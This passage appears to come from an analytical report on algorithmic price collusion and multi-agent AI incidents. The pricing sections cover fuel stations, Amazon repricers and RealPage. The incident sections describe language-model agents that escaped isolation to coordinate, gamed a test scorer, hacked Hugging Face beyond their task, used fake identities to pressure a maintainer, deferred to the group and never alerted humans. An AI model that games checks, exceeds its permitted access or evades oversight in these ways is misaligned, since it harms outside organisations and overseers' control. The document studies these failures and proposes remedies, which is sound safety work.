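People may also refuse to use an algorithm that would collude. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithms colluded, but there was little sign of extra collusion when people could choose whether to use them. The paper describes this result as a possible lower bound, since firms that expected an algorithm to raise profits would adopt it more often.

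### Three routes to high prices

Pricing software can raise prices in at least three ways:

- *Separate learning*: each seller's program learns from its own results, and the programs end up keeping prices high, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues.
- *Fast rules*: sellers use fixed rules, such as matching the cheapest rival, that learn nothing but react within minutes.
- *A shared supplier*: competitors give their data to one company, whose software can recommend the prices that earn the most for all of them together.

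Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology than others. Suppose one shop changes its prices once a week and its rival matches any cut within an hour. If the slow shop cuts its price, it gains customers for an hour at most and then earns less on every sale for the rest of the week. So it has little reason to cut, and the fast shop can charge more too.

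(Firms can also agree on prices themselves and use software to carry out the agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* mentions a British cartel of poster sellers that used simple algorithms. That is ordinary price fixing, and existing law covers it.)

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database almost immediately, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these records for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. According to the trade press, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in Germany in mid-2017, but nobody had published a list of the stations that bought it.

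The researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each of these three measures, they used a statistical test to find the week when the station's behaviour shifted most. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures shifted within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, and more than half of their shifts came in the spring or summer of 2017. Among stations whose number of daily price changes shifted, the average rose from six to nine. Among those whose response times shifted, the average fell from 64 minutes to 54, a modest improvement given that the software's makers advertise it as rapid.

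Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so the researchers needed a reason for adopting that was unrelated to a station's own circumstances. They used the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. Economists call such a variable an instrument. A brand that offers training and subsidies makes all its stations more likely to install the software, regardless of local conditions. When the share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 percentage points.

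The table shows the estimated changes in margins, which averaged about 8.3 cents a litre without the software. I calculated the ranges from the published standard errors. A market here is a postcode.

| Who adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stations with no rival in the postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Stations with rivals | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
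| One station in a two-station market | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both stations in a two-station market | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The last row shows a 38% increase. Drivers in those markets paid about 4 cents more per litre including tax, or €2 more for a 50-litre tank.

Assad and colleagues emphasise that lone stations gained nothing significant, but the uncertainty range for those stations includes the whole estimated gain for stations with rivals. The two-station markets are better evidence, because a single adopter should also have profited if the software only predicted demand better. However, both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets, so the 38% estimate is uncertain.

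Margins also took time to rise. In markets where both stations adopted, they were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is clearly different from zero. We would expect this delay if the programs had to learn to keep prices high. If they had simply been bad at competing, margins would have started high and fallen as the programs improved.

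Stations also reacted differently to each other once both had adopted pricing algorithms. A station was 18 percentage points more likely to match its rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match an increase. The station that usually charged more had undercut the other on about three days a month before, and now almost never did. A fixed matching rule could produce the same behaviour without learning, although it would presumably work from the first day.

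The size of the estimate depends on the method. The often-quoted margin increases of 9% for adopters in general and 28% for two-station markets come from Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that inferred adoption from four signs, including how a station responded to oil prices and the weather. In that version, the increase is about 15% for adopters in general and almost 40% in markets with two or three stations that all adopted. In the version published in 2024, margins in these small markets still rise only if every station adopts.

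The strongest alternative explanation is that the brands changed something besides their software. If a brand decided in 2017 to manage its stations' prices more closely and compete less aggressively, the price records could show the same sudden shifts, and researchers using the instrument would attribute the higher margins to software. This explanation fits less well with the markets where only one station adopted, since a less aggressive brand should have raised margins there too. But nobody has confirmed which stations used the software. One supplier, a2i Systems, told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, contrary to its advertising. A direct comparison without the instrument also shows almost no effect on margins, which the researchers attribute to differences between adopters and other stations.

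The study also can't show how the effect arose. Neighbouring stations may have used separate learning programs, or they may have used the same software supplier. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would at least show whether the stations shared a supplier.

### Online sellers that undercut and reset

On Amazon, several merchants often sell the same product, and most customers buy from whichever offer the site features, usually one of the cheapest. Many merchants pay for repricing software that automatically undercuts competitors. The merchant sets the size of the undercut and a minimum price.

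If two sellers use such programs, start at $20 and undercut each other by a cent at a time, both soon reach their minimum of $12. Some software therefore adds a reset, which returns the price to $20 once it reaches the minimum. The rival's program, still set to price a cent lower, follows it up to $19.99, and the decline begins again. If prices fall steadily, they average about $16 instead of $12. This happens without either program learning or making threats, and the second seller may not know that its rule has helped to raise the price.

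In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff measures both effects. Merchants that started using repricing software lowered their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. When a merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Together, these average changes would leave market prices almost unchanged, although the estimates come from different sets of markets. Musolff's model implies that if more merchants adopted resets, prices could eventually average the monopoly level over the cycle. But these cycles were still fairly rare at the time of the study, even among products where at least one merchant used repricing software.

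The main alternative explanation is that merchants start resetting when they expect prices to rise anyway, for example because a competitor is running out of stock. Software failures help test this, because the repricing company's system was sometimes overloaded and didn't carry out scheduled resets. Competitors charged more on days when the reset went through than on days when it failed, so resets do seem to raise rivals' prices. That comparison covers only the immediate effect, which is much smaller than 11.4%, so the size of the long-run increase is less certain.

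The effect of repricing on buyers also depends on how they shop. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines programs that choose advertising bids as well as prices. If these programs learn to bid less against one another, sellers' costs fall and prices may fall too, so coordination between sellers can leave buyers better off. In the paper's Amazon data, the relationship between algorithm use and prices depended on how hard it was for customers to search. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices exceed the competitive level when shoppers compare many products, as they do with electronics, but not when they buy one of the first items they see.

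### Rental software and the response to demand

Apartment rents provide the best evidence on shared suppliers, because researchers know which company's software many of the buildings used. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that landlords used a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four US rentals in apartment buildings.

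Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected landlords' adoption decisions by hand from press releases, archived web pages and social media profiles. They combined these with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Their aim was to separate two effects of the software. It might help a landlord respond faster to changes in demand, or it might recommend rents that maximise the joint profit of all the landlords who use it. The two effects predict different patterns:

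| Comparison | Faster response to demand | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters against others in a downturn | Lower rents, more tenants | Higher rents, fewer tenants |
| Adopters against others in an upturn | Higher rents, fewer tenants | Higher rents, fewer tenants |
| Adopters in areas with more adopters | Rents and occupancy move the same way | Higher rents, fewer tenants |

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged less than similar buildings and had more tenants, so the software helped them respond to demand. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had fewer tenants, which fits both better response to demand and coordination. The comparison between areas favours coordination. Where more buildings used the same program, adopters charged more and had fewer tenants. The number of buildings using a competing program made no significant difference.

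Higher local costs could produce the same pattern if they happened to be highest where the software was most common. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, and used this to calculate the most profitable markup if landlords maximized their own profit and if users of the same program maximized their joint profit. If a flat rents for $1,500 and the landlord considers only its own profit, the best markup might be $300, which implies a cost of $1,200. If the landlord also counts the profit of others using the same program, the best markup might be $325, which implies a cost of $1,175. The true costs aren't observed, but under the correct explanation the implied costs should be unrelated to factors that affect only markups. Among users of the same program, joint profit did better on this test than separate profit. They found no significant evidence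 of coordination between users of different programs.

The markups in the two models differ by an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019, but this isn't a measured rise in rents. For the 4.2 million homes where landlords used the software, the difference comes to about $1.3 billion a year, slightly less than the $1.5 billion that Calder-Wang and Kim report. By 2019, RealPage had bought its main competitor, and the test for full coordination across the merged company was inconclusive.

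Shared information is the most serious alternative explanation. If a program tells landlords more about local demand, their rents may change even though each landlord still maximises only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish this from collusion. Both of the original researchers worked on it, so they evidently regard the question as open. The distinction may not matter much to renters, but it affects the remedy. Banning the use of competitors' private data would stop the information sharing, but a program might still be able to maximise joint profit using public data.

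Coordination may also be real but not very profitable. According to a PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a nearly full building has few flats to offer tenants who leave a more expensive one. Its owner is therefore a weak competitor, and landlords gain little by coordinating. If that is right, the $25 is a poor guide to industries with spare capacity, where coordination could cost buyers more.

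Harrington (2024) proposes a test for the narrower question of whether the firms and their supplier agreed on adoption. The average price among adopters should rise with the number of adopters if adoption was coordinated, but shouldn't depend on that number if firms decided independently. The higher rents in areas with more users of the same program fit coordinated adoption, but the doubt about local costs applies here too.

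### The RealPage cases

Renters began to sue in late 2022. Their class actions accused RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators of colluding to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US Department of Justice filed its own suit in August 2024, and several states joined the litigation.

The states' allegations appear in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Landlords allegedly gave RealPage private information about their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies, and RealPage used it to recommend rents to their competitors. It also allegedly used several methods to get property managers to accept the recommendations automatically. This matters because a landlord who expects everyone else to charge the recommended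 rent can often earn more by charging slightly less. If managers accept the recommendations without reviewing them, nobody undercuts the others, and the landlords don't need threats to keep rents high.

The defendants who settled the class actions deny any wrongdoing. An early ruling also made the renters' case harder. US courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, but for most other arrangements plaintiffs must prove that the arrangement harmed competition overall, a standard called the rule of reason. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court in the class actions chose this standard, noting that the landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly, had not left pricing entirely to the algorithm and had no way to punish one another.

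These are sensible reasons to doubt that a traditional cartel existed, but weaker reasons to doubt that landlords coordinated through software. A shared supplier can make direct communication unnecessary, and simulated sellers have kept prices high without punishing one another for price cuts. The strongest point for the defence is that landlords could reject the recommendations. To judge whether they coordinated, it would be more useful to know how often they did so, and whether they mostly rejected high rents or low ones, than whether they ever spoke to one another.

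As of December 2026, the main cases stand as follows:

- *Renters' class actions*: the court approved settlements in October 2026. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, gives the total as $359,925,000, for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices.
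- *Department of Justice*: it reached a settlement with RealPage in November 2025.
- *States*: nine states are still suing RealPage. It argued that the federal settlement had made their claims pointless, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports, but around the start of October 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. The landlord LivCor has agreed to pay the states $7 million and to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents.
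- *District of Columbia*: two more landlords have agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. The case against RealPage and other landlords was due to go before a jury in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

The class settlement doesn't establish that the software raised rents, because the court never decided who was right. If the economists' estimate of an extra $25 a month is correct, renters of 4.2 million homes would have overpaid by about $8.9 billion over the seven years the settlement covers, and the fund would return about 4 cents of each dollar overpaid.

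### Language models in real shops

Experiments have tested language-model sellers, but no field study from 2025 or 2026 isolates their effect on prices in real shops. In October 2026, Lee judged that there was substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice, but the field studies Lee cites all concern older software.

The older studies still help us design a field test. A retailer could let a language model set prices in a random half of its shops and compare them with the rest, which would solve the problem that adopters differ from other sellers. But in the small German petrol markets, margins rose only when every station had adopted, so a trial by one retailer might find no harm to buyers even if prices would rise once its competitors used similar agents. A better test would also compare towns where competitors already use such agents with towns where they don't,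 record which company supplied each agent, and run for well over a year.

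## Incidents in which agents joined forces against an outside organisation

In July 2026, about 700 language-model agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in their tasks. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It had given tens of thousands of agents separate tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and the attackers came from this group. The attackers ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied four private code repositories.

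Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. In one, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, analysed the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote before acting. OpenAI described the other in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which also covers the months before the attack.

Agents in OpenAI's training runs were leaving notes for one another by May, when one asked if anybody had a file it needed for its task. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that appear to have coordinated made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service its agents had been using, which erased their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had set up a new message board. They had sent over 70,000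 messages and files by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its agents a week later.

### Tasks that no agent could solve alone

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved exercise came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. This fits a pattern in animals, which have the most to gain from companions when they rarely succeed alone. Agents with more computing power for reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board.

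Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer code for any exercise without solving it. But the instructions required them to use a particular weakness in the software, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had got the code another way. Most of their later work was an attempt to understand or fool that scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there, as METR and Redwood explained to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

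According to METR, OpenAI's tests did not include this check. The agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had, so the attack could not have earned them anything more. This supports Rose and colleagues' argument that the hack left no agent better off. But the agents attacked because they expected to benefit. An assessor who worked out the gains from the real scoring rule would have predicted no attack, so assessors also need to find out what the agents believe the rule is.

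We can't say how much more the agents achieved together than they would have separately, because nobody has published a run of the same agents on the same tasks without a shared channel. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent could not have. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treats that answer, but it can help other agents to learn this. METR also cautions that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

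Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an Anthropic experiment that compared coordinated agents with separate ones. For the same amount of text processed, the two groups found about the same number of software flaws. Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack, partly because many agents can act before the defenders respond. That seems plausible here, since the agents went from controlling one Hugging Face server process to administrator-level access across several systems in under 13 hours. But that speed doesn't show that a single agent would have failed.

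### A benefit that every agent could use

OpenAI scored each agent on its own exercise, but a general way to fool the scorer would have worked for every agent with an impossible task. One agent's use of it would not have reduced the benefit to the others, so members had no reason to keep discoveries to themselves or to turn newcomers away.

Even so, we might expect free riding in such a large group. Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding the method, and 500 agents are already looking. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 99.3%. One more agent raises that chance by less than 0.01 percentage points, so it should join only if doing so takes almost no effort.

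METR did not see agents free riding by leaving the general work to others and waiting for the results, although agents preferred work that would also help with their own exercise, and a small fraction worked only on that exercise. The most likely reason is that an agent that believed its exercise was impossible had no better use for its remaining computing budget.

Some agents risked their own task for the group, which is harder to explain. In several experiments, the volunteer was likely to crash or end its own run, so only the others could use what it learned. Many of these volunteers had less to lose than it might seem. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the answer code. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after deciding its own chances were probably close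 to zero.

Agents didn't always put the group first. The agent that invented one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit, as we would expect from an agent that cares about its own score. The other cases suggest that agents have at least a weak preference for helping peers, which is enough for an agent to make a sacrifice when it thinks it has nothing to lose.

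### Roles and the rush to join

The attack counts as collaboration on the Boesches' scale because agents specialised in different parts of it. A few agents assigned work to the rest. One agent, which concentrated on fooling the scorer, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled, 9 had received work that could be traced to it. Agents also developed signals for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job, but these didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

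At first, about 20% of the agents on the board were targeting Hugging Face. On 11 July, one of them showed that it could extract data from the company's servers, and within hours over 90% of the 533 agents then active had joined. This resembles chimpanzee hunts in which one keen hunter makes it easier for others to follow.

The 90% covers agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and it includes some that may have taken part only briefly. It is not an estimate of how often agents in general would join an attack. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, at most 6% if there were 20,000. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

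Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. By then, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. We can't tell from this whether the coalition depended on its leaders, even though it resembles the natural experiment in which an impact hunter dies. Many followers stopped too, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

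### Recognising that the attack was out of scope

Ignorance doesn't explain why the agents joined. METR examined 10 to 30 transcripts for this question and found that agents often wrote that their actions were unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise.

Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part. Another avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to ask for access to some data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation.

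No agent warned a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained as a team also largely stopped reporting misconduct in some tests, although it almost always refused to take part. In this attack, agents rarely refused and never reported it, so dissent within the group did very little to protect Hugging Face.

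### Score, training or imitation

METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
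| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the exercise's target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the first figure is high enough that moderate errors would not change the conclusion that the agents mostly wanted a passing score. OpenAI's review of earlier training supports this. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned the reward.

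Wanting a good score explains why an agent looked for a way to cheat, but doesn't fully explain why it took orders from strangers or gave up its own run. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information through an official tool, and it believes this training led agents to collaborate through improvised channels too. In a review of one training run, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data, had risen sharply. Some agents' reasoning reads like a subordinate's. One that had promised to run a risky experiment wrote, "We should obey collective."

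About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. METR's main set of transcripts from the board contains 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If these figures are representative, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. This rough comparison fits the idea that the research model's training mattered, but the two groups may have had different budgets or arrived at different times. It also can't separate the effects of training for collaboration from those of training for persistence.

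The third explanation is that the agents imitated one another. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson takes such reasoning as a sign that bad behaviour spread from agent to agent, but notes that the agents may have been using their peers to justify what they were already inclined to do. The sudden rush on 11 July is consistent with imitation, but hundreds of copies of one model could also have responded to the same discovery in the same way independently. An experimenter could test for imitation by telling all the agents about the discovery and showing only some of them messages about peers joining in.

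The best-supported explanation of the agents' goal is that they were pursuing the score. The most plausible reason they did so as an organised group is that they had been trained to work under other agents, but the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's reading of its own records and includes no comparison with a model that lacked the training. Imitation may have made the group grow faster, but this explanation has the weakest support of the three.

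### What the investigators could not determine

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the research model, and METR could not run new tests on it. The investigators therefore can't confirm or reject OpenAI's account of the causes.

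METR had good coverage of the attack. It traced 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. That model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and had itself taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. The broad counts are more trustworthy than the finer judgements about motive.

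OpenAI's tests also differed from ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public coding product, and the tendency to compromise systems outside the exercise fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the same model can be much safer in one setting than in another, but it doesn't explain where the tendency came from.

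### A smaller case with a different developer's model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found related behaviour in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

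The most serious actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI attributes the fake identities to one agent, although Anderson describes the incident as agents coordinating to pressure the maintainer. An outsider who sees several accounts agreeing can't tell whether one agent or several control them.

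Agents did cooperate in another part of the test. One publicly offered to work with others on the same exercise, and left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent published its own login details for this purpose. As at OpenAI, helping another agent took little effort, and any number of agents could use the same help.

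This case shows that models other than OpenAI's also improvise cooperation, although it involved far fewer agents. It also suggests that impossible tasks only partly explain the behaviour. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but others acted outside its scope even when they had the instructions they needed. Anderson suspects that Anthropic uses similar training in delegation. If so, the two cases could share a cause, but Anthropic would have to confirm the similarity.

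In its first report, AISI could not say how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people. According to iTnews, the agent that targeted the software project wrote that the website hosting it was probably real, yet seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. That mistake could keep a model from acting on any concern for third parties it has learned, because an agent that thinks a person is a character in a test has no reason to consider harm to that person.

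## Changing rewards and rules so that the coalition does not form

OpenAI's agents lost no reward for damaging Hugging Face, and the most direct remedy is to penalize them for such damage. An assessor should start with this remedy because a developer can change its agents' rewards without anyone else's help, whereas changing a market requires its operator and changing the law requires a legislature.

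### Charging agents for the outsider's loss

Let *G* be the coalition's total gain, *L* the outsider's loss and *w* the weight the rewards put on that loss. If the rewards subtract a total of *wL* from the members, joining is no longer worthwhile when *wL* > *G*. In the stag hunt, the hunters gain 2 and the stag loses 10, so any weight above 0.2 is enough.

If each member of a coalition receives the full reward for a shared success, each also has to receive the full penalty for an outsider's loss, not a share of it. Suppose ten agents each get 100 points for the same success, which is worth only 100 to their developer. Their combined *G* is 1,000. If an outsider's loss of 300 is fully weighted but split ten ways, each agent loses only 30 points, so all ten go ahead.

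The condition must also hold for every harmful plan, including the mild ones. In the example of the two shops, whose buyers purchase 12 − *p* units at a price of *p*, the monopoly price gains the shops 36 and costs buyers 54. A weight *w* just above two thirds on the buyers' loss would deter the monopoly price, but the shops can still choose a lower one. If they jointly maximise their profit minus *w* times the buyers' loss, their best price is 12(1 − *w*)/(2 − *w*).

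| Weight on buyers' loss | Price the shops choose | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 29.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Giving buyers' losses partial weight in the sellers' reward reduces the harm, but only full weight removes it. The first small price rise moves money from buyers to sellers almost one for one, so it still increases the sellers' reward if buyers' losses count at anything less than full value.

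The table also shows that if a developer's estimate is half the true loss, giving it full weight has the same effect as giving the true loss a weight of 0.5, and buyers still lose 40. To estimate the loss, the developer needs to know what buyers would have paid and bought under competition. Some losses, such as Hugging Face's stolen code, have no obvious price.

It is hard to design a penalty that covers every outsider the agents might harm. When researchers stopped sellers in a simulated auction from messaging one another, some made deals with a buyer at the other traders' expense. A penalty that counts only the buyers' losses could similarly lead agents to harm someone the developer forgot. For hacking agents, it is probably easier to penalise any contact with systems outside an approved list than to estimate each victim's loss. The penalty must still be large enough to make up for undetected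 breaches, so if the developer catches one in ten, it has to be more than ten times the gain.

Some experiments penalise a sign of collusion instead of the loss it causes. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* describes one by Chica and colleagues (2024), in which competing platforms learned to set prices by Q-learning. The platforms colluded reliably until the researchers penalised any platform that charged more than the market average. Collusion then fell sharply, almost to zero, as the penalty grew. But if the average covers only the colluding platforms and they all charge the same high price, none of them is above it, so this penalty may do more to stop prices rising than to bring them down.

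*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* penalises retaliation during training. The method compares the prices a seller charges after a rival undercuts it with the prices it charges otherwise, and reduces the seller's reward in proportion to the difference. Suppose a seller picks a low price 90% of the time after being undercut and 20% of the time otherwise. The difference is 0.7, so the seller loses 0.7λ per period, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.14. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, each seller earns only about 0.11 more under monopoly than under competition, so this penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. A λ of 0.05, which would reduce the penalty to 0.035, made little difference to collusion.

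The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion. Two sellers that always charge a high price never retaliate, so the penalty never applies to them. The method therefore also gives each seller invented experiences in which it undercut its rival and the rival did not respond. With both changes, the average profit gain fell from 0.88 to less than 0.01.

The penalty avoids the need to measure anyone's loss, but it targets only collusion that depends on threats. It might do nothing about the seller that picks prices at random and leads its rival to charge more without reacting to that rival. And a firm that profits from its program's high prices has no reason to install the penalty, so somebody would have to require it.

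### Removing what drives agents together

A developer can also stop giving every agent the full reward for the same success. The agents then work together less well on legitimate tasks, and outsiders are only partly protected, since three simulated predators did about as well with individual rewards as with a shared one.

Changing the payoffs can also make the outcome worse. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect and their payoffs total −4. Adding a reward worth 2 makes one player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, while the other still defects. If the indifferent player chooses at random, the expected total falls to −4.5. After any change, the assessor should solve the whole game again.

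Removing agents' need for partners is often simpler. Agents on OpenAI's message board mostly discussed exercises that no model had solved. A developer can remove impossible tasks, or give agents an approved way to report that a task is impossible and score that report as a success. It can also drop training that encourages such coordination, although Claude models kept fixing prices after Anthropic removed one suspected cause.

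### Breaking up a coalition that has already formed

In *Sticky Collusion* (October 2026), Joshua Cahyono tested what it takes to end collusion between two language-model agents. In every episode, each agent checked a short program for bugs, then accepted or rejected its partner's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. Logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but the agents had only two rounds of messages, with each message limited to 200 characters. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything.

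Agents usually earned more, however, by accepting their partner's work than by rejecting it. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict on the partner's work was correct, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own work was correct. The third party is whoever relies on these checks.

Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. After a pair colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times, making one change each time. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models and 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

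| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty per unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
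| New partner, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages deleted, rewards stopped | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| All memory deleted, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. Once pairs had begun colluding, memory was enough to sustain it.

The zeros for a new partner are misleading. After the rewards had stopped, the agent that had lost its memory always rejected, so no episode counted as collusive. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, with the models in the same order as in the table.

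Collusion returned while the rewards continued. It formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, even when both agents were new. Collusion also formed again in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model. By contrast, pricing programs that learn by trial and error lost most of their coordination when they met a new rival, so an assessor can't expect the same remedy to work on both kinds of agent.

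The penalty may have failed to end the collusion only because it was too small. Suppose the partner's work is sound 90% of the time. Accepting it then earns 9 points on average and loses 10, for a net −1, while rejecting it earns 1. The agent gains only 2 points by obeying the rule, and it risks losing more than that if its partner responds by rejecting its work. The audit message, which named the violation, worked much better on GPT-6-Luna than the lost points alone, so it is worth telling language-model agents why they have lost reward.

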